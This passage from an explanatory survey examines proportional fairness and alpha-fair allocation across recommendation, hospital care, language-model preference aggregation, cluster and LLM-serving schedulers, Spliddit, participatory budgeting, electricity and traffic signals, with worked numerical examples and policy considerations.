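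As with the scheduler, an item's overall quality does not affect its share. If Y's click rates were only 4 percent, it would still get half the visitors. A seller with a poor item may welcome that, but visitors have to look at the item, and the product of the items' impacts does not include visitors' interests. A shop could include those interests by adding terms for visitors or by giving better items more weight, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give.

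Not all later work uses the product. Wang and Chen describe a 2024 method by Dinh and colleagues that instead weights groups by exposure rank, giving the most weight to the group with the least exposure.

### Prediction followed by allocation

A hospital that shares out care usually has to predict who will benefit. Wang and Chen study how errors in those predictions affect a fair allocation.

Suppose patient i gets an amount d_i of care, each unit costs c_i and brings a benefit r_i, and the budget is Q. No care means zero utility. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of log(r_i d_i), which equals

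(log r_1 + … + log r_m) + (log d_1 + … + log d_m).

The allocation cannot change the first bracket, so the benefits drop out. The second bracket is largest when the m patients get equal shares of the money, as the two workers did of the machine's hour:

d_i = Q/(m c_i).

The predicted benefits therefore have no effect on the allocation, whether or not they are accurate. A hospital that used this rule would not need the prediction model.

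For other values of α, errors in estimated benefit change the allocation, and whether an underestimated patient gains or loses depends on α. Suppose two patients have equal costs, and their benefits per unit are 4 and 1, but the model underestimates the first patient's benefit as 1, so both receive equal shares. At α = 0.5, the first patient should have received 80 percent of the money and so loses from the error. At α = 2, the first patient should have received a third and so gains from it.

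The protection is weaker outside this simple case. With several kinds of care, underestimating all of one patient's benefits by 20 percent still doesn't change the allocation at α = 1, but misjudging which kind of care helps the patient most does. The uniform error has no effect because it only multiplies the patient's utility by a constant. With positive baselines, the size of the benefits affects the allocation, as it did when people were selected for interviews under proportional fairness.

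Wang and Chen used records of 48,784 patients, of whom 11.4 percent were Black. They used the number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical expenses to construct each patient's benefit, and trained models to predict it from 147 other features. The hospital's budget was 30 percent of the cost of giving every patient one unit of care. They used their two-level measure as the decision rule, with Black patients and all other patients as the groups.

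They compared training only for accurate predictions with training that also reduced regret and disparity. Regret is the fraction of the best fairness score that the allocation loses because of prediction errors. Disparity is how much the size of the errors differs between groups. The table gives results at α = 2 for the largest of their three prediction models.

| What training minimised | Regret | Disparity | Prediction error |
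|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
| Regret | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| Regret and disparity | 0.129 | 27.2 | 144.5 |
| All three, fixed weights | 0.130 | 25.3 | 126.8 |
| All three, Nash-MTL weights | 0.129 | 25.8 | 126.4 |

Training on regret alone produced good allocations from poor predictions. Training on disparity as well prevented most of the harm to the predictions without increasing regret. Including regret helped more with simpler prediction models. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the best method cut regret by 33 percent with a linear model but only 7 percent with the largest model.

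The last two rows also test Nash-MTL, in which the three training aims are the "users". Its weights did no better than fixed weights with the largest model and did worse with the linear model, where regret was 0.172 compared with 0.131 for fixed weights, and disparity was 76.7 compared with 34.1. In a second experiment with artificial data and three resources, Nash-MTL usually had the lowest average regret, but its lead was always smaller than the variation between runs.

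Wang and Chen tested α at 0.5, 1.5 and 2, but never at 1. With a single resource, regret at α = 1 is always zero, so there would have been nothing to test. They found that training on regret stopped helping at 0.5 and 1.5, and explain that the allocation reacts more sharply to errors when α is larger. That is not quite right for a single resource, where a 10 percent error changes a patient's amount, relative to others in the group, by about 10 percent at α = 0.5 but only about 5 percent at α = 2. The damage to the score does increase, because at α = 2 the score penalises low utilities heavily.

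### Conflicting preferences in language models

People who rate a language model's answers often disagree. Developers commonly pool the ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling implicitly applies a rule for combining preferences, and the raters may not represent society.

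The rules give different results here, as they did for the shared radio. If 60 percent of users like only answer A and 40 percent like only answer B, maximising average utility gives A every time. Maximising the product of users' utilities, often called Nash welfare, gives A 60 percent of the time. Max-min fairness gives each answer half the time.

A method called "Nash learning from human feedback" would also give A every time, because it does not use the product. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains that the method looks for an equilibrium of a game between two ways of answering, in which the winner is the one users prefer. The product and the equilibrium both come from John Nash, but a majority can win everything in the equilibrium.

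The main difficulty with using the product is that it depends on where each person's zero lies. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, assuming that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards leaves every difference the same, so no number of comparisons can locate that person's zero. Max-min fairness has the same problem, but the average does not.

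One could measure each person's gains relative to their least preferred answer. If one user's rewards for answers A and B are 3 and 1, and another's are 1 and 2, then the first user gains 2 from A and nothing from B, while the second gains nothing from A and 1 from B. The product of their expected gains is highest when A and B are each chosen with probability one half. Measuring gains relative to an existing model's answers would be closer to Nash's disagreement point, but it would not count the benefit people already get from that model.

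*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also gives a general argument for adding utilities, based on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society has to rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Someone who prefers the product has to reject the condition that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. The product is higher for the even lottery than for either A or B, but a society that met this condition could not prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. People who think a coin toss is fairer than simply choosing a winner will not find the condition compelling.

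In 2024, Zhong and colleagues compared the three rules directly by learning a separate reward for each party and training one model under average, product and max-min objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes this as the only earlier work of its kind to go beyond weighted sums, and notes that the method takes a lot of computing and requires retraining whenever the rule changes.

Later research has gone in other directions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies social welfare to the earlier decision of whose feedback to collect, with utility defined as the quality of the training data for each type of user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep average utility as the goal but guarantee results for every group in a list chosen beforehand. Their method needs only one comparison from each user and trains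 a single model that can answer groups differently. In experiments with people's ratings of coffee and artificial ratings of text, it brought every group closer to the best average utility that group could have. For the worst-off group, it improved substantially on Nash learning from human feedback.

Answering groups differently avoids much of the conflict, because an answer that suits one person, unlike bandwidth or hospital care, uses up nothing that another person needs. The choice between the average, the product and max-min fairness matters most when everyone has to get the same answer, for instance when a developer decides what a model should refuse to do.

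### Whether α = 1 wins on evidence

To show that α = 1 works best, researchers would have to fix the utilities and their zero point, test values of α above and below 1, and judge the results by a standard that does not assume α = 1. Ban and Ji come closest to doing this. Their results favour α = 2, although they report no values below 1.

Other researchers choose the logarithm for properties that other values of α share. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) describes a network that learns to divide whole items among several recipients. Each recipient's utility is the total value of the items they get, or zero if they get none, and training maximises the average logarithm of these utilities. The stated reason is that this encourages allocations that give everyone something, but every α above 1 also rules out zero utilities.

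Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies software agents that learn to cooperate in simple games. It ranked candidate training settings once by the agents' total reward and once by Nash welfare. In one game, the top-ranked setting differed in only 15 of 126 cases. Where it differed, the setting chosen by Nash welfare often had a slightly lower average reward but much less variation between runs. This is some evidence for choosing Nash welfare over total reward, but not for choosing it over α = 0.5 or α = 2.

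The best reason for using α = 1 in machine learning is therefore scale invariance. This reason is strongest in multi-task training, where losses have no common unit and making no update provides a natural zero point. It is weaker in federated learning, where participants usually measure the same kind of loss and there is no natural zero point, so someone has to choose one. Elsewhere, the choice of α = 1 looks more like habit, as in the reinforcement-learning papers that adopted it because it was popular.

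A developer who knows which kind of fairness matters can also optimise for it directly. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) presents a method that lets the user pick a fairness measure, then searches for the weights on each group's loss that give the best result on that measure. The search covers only efficient models, in which no group's loss could fall without another's rising. On real datasets with seven fairness measures, the method improved the chosen measure compared with equal weighting and with minimising the worst group's loss, without reducing accuracy. The user still has to choose and defend a measure, but can do so in terms of what happens to the groups.

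## Proportional fairness in allocation policy

In machine learning, the "users" are often tasks or training aims, but when a rule divides computing time, an inheritance, public money or electricity, people have to accept the shares they get. Few organisations have used proportional fairness for these purposes. Of the cases below, only the website Spliddit is a clear deployment. Shockwave, a scheduler for computing clusters, reached the prototype stage, and the rest are models or proposals.

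### Computing clusters

A data centre runs many jobs at once, and they need processors and memory in different proportions. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues at Berkeley proposed dominant resource fairness as a rule for dividing these resources. A job's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest fraction of the data centre's total. The rule makes the jobs' shares of their dominant resources as equal as possible.

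Suppose job A needs all the processors and a third of the memory to run at full speed, while job B needs half the processors and all the memory. Dominant resource fairness runs both at two-thirds of full speed, which uses every processor but leaves a ninth of the memory idle. Proportional fairness, with speed as the utility, runs A at 60 percent of full speed and B at 80 percent, which uses all the processors and memory. A runs 10 percent slower than under dominant resource fairness, and B runs 20 percent faster.

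Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, argue for proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the jobs' speeds. They prove that if a rule maximises the sum of the same concave function of each job's speed, it always divides a single resource equally only when that function is the logarithm.

Their main argument concerns jobs that arrive and finish at random. Suppose processors are 99 percent busy and memory is half busy, and each type of job needs a tenth as much of its minor resource as of its dominant one. Their formulas for heavy load give processor-heavy jobs about 1 percent of full speed under both proportional fairness and dominant resource fairness. Memory-heavy jobs get about 10 percent under proportional fairness but only 1 percent under dominant resource fairness, even though they barely use the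 scarce processors. Proportional fairness has a smaller advantage when demand for the two resources is balanced.

Proportional fairness can let users gain by lying about what a job needs, and the case for dominant resource fairness is that it does not. Under proportional fairness, if job A needs half the processors and all the memory, and job B the reverse, both run at 67 percent of full speed. If A's owner claims that it needs two-thirds of the processors, A rises to 75 percent and B falls to 50. But if there are two jobs like B, the same lie lowers A's speed from 67 to 50 percent. In *Multi-resource fairness* (2014), Bonald and Roberts conclude that lying does not help when the mix of jobs keeps changing, because they found no way of lying that works. Their conclusion is reasonable for a busy public cluster, but less so for a few departments that run the same jobs every night and know each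 other's needs.

Proportional fairness for clusters existed only as a model in these papers, while Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large datasets, already offered dominant resource fairness. Bonald and Roberts acknowledged that clusters then had so much spare capacity that the choice of rule hardly mattered.

A scheduler often does not know how long a job will take. *The Power of Proportional Fairness for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling under Polyhedral Constraints* (2024) studies this case theoretically. The scheduler recalculates speeds only when a job arrives or finishes, so n jobs require at most 2n calculations.

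### Shockwave

*Shockwave* (Zheng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) is a scheduler for clusters that train machine-learning models. It extends the equal-budget market over time because a training job can speed up partway through. If a job's speed doubles after 10 of 20 rounds, its utility is 30 units of progress, whereas a scheduler that used only the initial speed would calculate 20.

One measure of fairness is a job's finishing time divided by the product of the time it would take alone and the number of competing jobs. A ratio above 1 means the job finished later than it would have under equal sharing. In theory, a market with equal budgets and perfect foresight keeps every ratio at or below 1.

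The Shockwave prototype ran 120 jobs on 32 graphics processors. It finished the batch about 1.3 times as fast as three existing fair schedulers, and its worst ratio was 1.82, about half of theirs on average. A scheduler designed to finish the batch as early as possible took about as long as Shockwave but treated 71 percent of jobs unfairly by this measure. In simulations with up to 256 processors, Shockwave treated about 4 percent of jobs unfairly.

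Shockwave got these results with a modified rule. It weights each job's logarithm by the fifth power of the job's predicted ratio, so a job with a predicted ratio of 1.2 counts 2.5 times as much as one with a ratio of 1. It also subtracts a penalty for finishing the batch late. Zheng and colleagues did not compare α = 1 with other values, so their tests support the scheduler as a whole more than the choice of α = 1.

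In simulation, another scheduler, Pollux, had an average completion time a third as long as Shockwave's, but it treated jobs less fairly. Pollux can change how many processors a job uses, which the Shockwave prototype could not do.

### Processors for language models

Many users now share the processors that run language models. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, study agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete one task. Delays accumulate over those calls, so treating each call fairly does not ensure that each task makes fair progress.

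The delay measure compares the processing a task was entitled to under equal sharing with what it received, so 1 means a fair share and higher numbers mean a delay. Keeping an agent's earlier text in memory saves work but can block other agents. One scheduler that does this reached 3.5 times the throughput of first come, first served on one set of tasks, but its delay measure at the 99th percentile rose from 3.5 to 25.5 as more agents ran at once.

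Lee and colleagues' prototype, Duru, gives priority to agents that have fallen behind. It reduced the 99th-percentile delay by an average of 44 percent, with 92 to 127 percent of the throughput of leading systems. With zero baselines, proportional fairness would also share a processor equally, but Duru aims to reduce the longest delays, a goal closer to max-min fairness.

Other recent proposals define fairness differently. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) limits the delay that sharing can add to each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. *Equinox* (2025) keeps separate scores for users, who want quick answers, and for the operator, who wants busy processors. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) uses the term "α-fair", but its α takes values such as 50 and 150 and is unrelated to the alpha-fair family. None of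 these approaches maximises a sum of logarithms.

### Dividing whole items on Spliddit

Spliddit is a not-for-profit website that helps people divide rent, chores or an inheritance. To divide goods, it asks each person what every item is worth to them, then picks the allocation with the largest product of utilities. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (2018) reports that the site had served more than 130,000 users since November 2014 and had solved thousands of goods divisions. *Fair Division* (2020) says the product rule is used there daily.

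Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors proved in 2016 that this rule produces a Pareto-efficient allocation in which nobody envies another person by more than one item. Someone may prefer another person's bundle to their own, but removing a single, suitably chosen item from that bundle would end the envy. *EFX Exists for Three Agents* (2020) summarises the result.

The proof is short when the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values. Suppose Mia values her own items at v, which is above zero, and Leo's items at V, which is more than v. Of the items Leo has that Mia wants, take the one worth least to him relative to its worth to her, and let g be its value to her. That item makes up at most a fraction g/V of the value Leo places on his bundle. Giving it to Mia would therefore multiply the product of utilities by at least

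(1 − g/V)(1 + g/v).

The product is already as large as possible, so this number cannot exceed 1. That inequality simplifies to V − g ≤ v, so Mia would not prefer Leo's bundle without that item.

In this example, some envy remains.

| | Painting | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Mia | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Value to Leo | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The largest product is 40, with the painting and clock going to Leo and the lamp to Mia. Mia values the lamp at 5 and Leo's bundle at 7, but would value his bundle at only 1 without the painting. If Mia also got the clock, each would value their own bundle at 6 and neither would envy the other, but the product would be 36. The rule therefore selects a division with a larger total over one without envy. *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) studies a stricter condition, under which removing any one item from the envied bundle must end the envy.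 The allocation with the largest product fails this condition here, because Mia would still envy Leo if he lost the clock.

The result gives a reason to prefer α = 1 to other values. Suppose 20 identical items are worth 1 each to one person and 10 each to another. The product rule (α = 1) gives each person 10 items. At α = 2 the first person gets 15 and the second 5, and at α = 0.5 they get 2 and 18. In both cases, the person with fewer items envies the other by far more than one item. This example would not arise if both people had to spread the same number of points over the items.

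With two people and one item, someone must get zero, so every allocation has a product of zero. Caragiannis and co-authors handle such cases by first giving something to as many people as possible, then maximising the product for those people. This doesn't determine who gets the single item. Comparing products across different sets of people wouldn't settle it fairly, because the result would depend on the unit used to measure each person's utility.

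The envy guarantee does not restrict who gets a single item, because the loser's envy disappears once we remove that item from the winner's share. Similarly, nobody gets more than one interview or university place, so every selection of applicants meets the guarantee, including one that excludes an entire group.

Finding the largest product can also take impractically long when there are many items, although the site's users usually have few. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes a larger case, in which one of California's biggest school districts asked the Spliddit team how to share unused classrooms among charter schools. According to *EFX Exists for Three Agents*, the researchers used leximin fairness for that problem rather than maximizing the product. Leximin makes the worst-off as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on.

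### Public budgets

In participatory budgeting, which some cities use, residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. A park benefits many people at once, so nobody owns a bundle that others could envy. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) uses a different standard, the core. A budget is in the core if no group of voters could take a share of the money proportional to its size and spend it in a way that makes every member better off.

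Suppose 100 residents have $1 million to spend. A playground would benefit only 60 of them, and a footpath only the other 40. Each resident would get 3 units of utility if the whole budget went to the project that benefits them. Spending it all on street lights would benefit everyone, but would give each resident only 1 unit.

As with the shared radio, proportional fairness divides the money in proportion to the number of supporters, giving the playground $600,000 and the footpath $400,000. The groups then have utilities of 1.8 and 1.2. Neither group could get a higher utility with its own share.

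If the lights gave each person 2 units instead of 1, proportional fairness would spend the whole budget on them. Everyone would then have 2, which is more than either group could get alone. The rule thus protects a minority without splitting the money into separate funds, which would fail to fund projects that everyone values.

Fain and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of the logarithms of residents' utilities gives a budget in the core if the city can fund any part of a project and doubling all spending doubles everyone's utility. If utility doesn't rise in proportion to spending, the budget can fall outside the core. Suppose half the residents want only the playground, with utility that rises with spending to the power 0.9, and half want only the footpath, with a power of 0.3. A 1 percent increase in spending then raises the first group's utility by about three times as large a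 percentage as the second group's. Proportional fairness therefore gives the playground 75 percent of the money, although the footpath's supporters are half the population and would all be better off with half the budget. Fain and colleagues give a modified formula that stays in the core for a wider range of utilities.

Voters can also gain by lying. Suppose nine voters want only a library, and a tenth gets a utility of 1/3 from a fully funded library and 2/3 from a fully funded skate park. The rule spends the whole budget on the library. If the tenth voter claims to want only the skate park, the skate park gets a tenth of the budget, and that voter's true utility rises from 0.33 to 0.37. Fain and colleagues design a randomised method that limits the gain from such lies when there are many voters.

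Fain and colleagues also used a model to recalculate the results of seven real votes from the ballots, with between 200 and 3,000 voters in each. Each voter had approved a few projects, and the model counted how many of those received funding. In almost every vote, the core led to the same list of projects as maximising total utility. In Boston, with $1 million and more than 2,000 voters, the lists were identical. Fain and colleagues suggest that voters' preferences may have been roughly independent, so that no large minority shared a distinct set of preferences. The choice of rule would matter more in a city where one neighbourhood consistently wanted different projects from the rest.

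### Electricity

Li and colleagues compare five settings of α in a two-user version of their group electricity-buying model. Utility is again value minus payment, and the price per unit equals the total amount bought. The first user values x units at 3x − x². The paper gives the second user's value as 6x − x², but its results match 6x − 1.5x².

| α | First user's utility | Second user's utility | Total | Loss of total |
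|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 3.38 | 3.66 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.00 | 3.53 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 3.23 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 2.69 | 26% |
| infinity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 47% |

Moving from α = 0 to α = 0.5 nearly doubles the first user's utility and barely reduces the total. Moving from 0.5 to 1 raises the first user's utility by another 0.14 but lowers the second's by 0.44. Under max-min fairness, the company buys about a third less electricity than at α = 0. This lowers the price for the first user but leaves the second with less than a fifth of the electricity they would otherwise have. A regulator who looked only at this table might well choose α = 0.5.

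*Critical behaviour in charging of electric vehicles* (Carvalho, Buzna and colleagues, 2015) compares maximising total power (α = 0) with proportional fairness (α = 1) in simulations of two real local grids in California. Voltage falls with distance from the substation, so maximising total power serves the nearest cars on each branch first, and cars farther out wait until those have finished. Proportional fairness gives every car some power. The Gini index of charging times reached 0.91 when total power was maximised and 0.45 under proportional fairness.

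Carvalho and colleagues note that 0.45 is comparable to income inequality in the United States and so might be socially acceptable. The comparison is weak because a long wait for a charger is not like a low income. A more useful result is that, on one of the grids, proportional fairness could keep up with slightly more cars than maximising total power at each moment, so a rule that looks efficient minute by minute may serve fewer people over a day.

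### Traffic signals

Chen and Hooker list traffic signals as a frequent use of proportional fairness, but recent designs often start from queues or waiting times. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) considers how to limit traffic entering a city zone. One of its rules divides the entry time among intersections in proportion to their queues, and the alternative is a max-min rule.

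The queue rule is a weighted form of proportional fairness. *Store-Forward and its implications for Proportional Scheduling* (2014), which concerns data networks, weights each queue's logarithm by the queue's length. When the queues share a single budget of time, maximizing the weighted sum gives each queue time in proportion to its length.

Suppose 30 cars wait on one approach and 10 on another, with 60 seconds of green time to divide. If we count every car and take its utility to be the green time its approach gets, the split depends on α as follows.

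| α | Longer queue | Shorter queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 54 | 6 |
| 1 | 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 38 | 22 |
| infinity | 30 | 30 |

If a car's utility is instead the green time per waiting car, every α above zero gives 45 and 15 seconds. If the approaches count equally, regardless of how many cars are waiting, every α above zero gives each approach 30 seconds. A city might therefore find that its choice of α makes no difference once it has settled these points.

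Other designs use different formulas. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) shortens the busy direction's green time when drivers on the opposing lanes have waited a long time. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021), the parameter α sets how strongly the controller penalises unequal waits, so α = 1 does not mean proportional fairness.

### What a policy maker has to decide first

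In none of these cases did a public body adopt α = 1 by name. The school district's problem led to leximin, and the budget votes were recalculated for research. Some agency elsewhere may have adopted the rule. An agency that did so would still have to decide who counts, what to measure, where to set the zero point and what weights to use.

Suppose a city has $12 million for parks in two districts. North has 30,000 residents in 10,000 households, and South has 10,000 residents in 5,000 households. In the first row, every resident counts equally, a resident's utility is the amount spent in their district, and no spending gives zero utility. Each other row changes one of these choices and keeps α = 1.

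| Choice | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $9.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Count households instead of residents | $8.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Count districts instead of residents | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Measure park visits, which in South rise only with the square root of spending | $10.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Include $2 million that North already has | $8.5 million | $3.5 million |
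| Give each South resident double weight | $7.2 million | $4.8 million |

With the rest of the starting case unchanged, North would receive $10.8 million if α were 0.5 and $7.6 million if α were 2.

Who counts should depend on whom the policy is meant to serve. Counting districts gives each South resident three times the influence of a North resident. A city could defend that if it wanted to treat the districts as equal partners, but not if it promised to treat residents equally.

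An agency should measure something that matters to people, over a period that matters to them. In the parks example, counting visits penalises South because extra spending there brings fewer additional visits. A city that wanted to improve access might consider that the wrong result. The agency should also specify the period because, as the charging model shows, equal power at each moment and equal progress over a day can require different allocations.

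The zero point can mean receiving nothing from the programme, having nothing at all, or staying with current practice. Spliddit ignores what heirs already own, so a rich heir and a poor one have the same zero point. The model of air traffic delays measured each airline's savings relative to existing practice, which protects any advantages airlines had under that practice. An agency that wants to correct past inequality should not use current practice as its zero point without adjusting for that inequality.

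Weights need the tightest limits. If mixtures of feasible allocations are also feasible, almost any efficient allocation that gives everyone something is proportionally fair under some set of weights. An official who could set the weights after seeing the results could therefore present a favoured allocation as the output of a neutral formula. Publishing the weights in advance, with a reason for each departure from equal weights, would make that harder. Some weights may also be illegal for jobs and other places covered by discrimination law.
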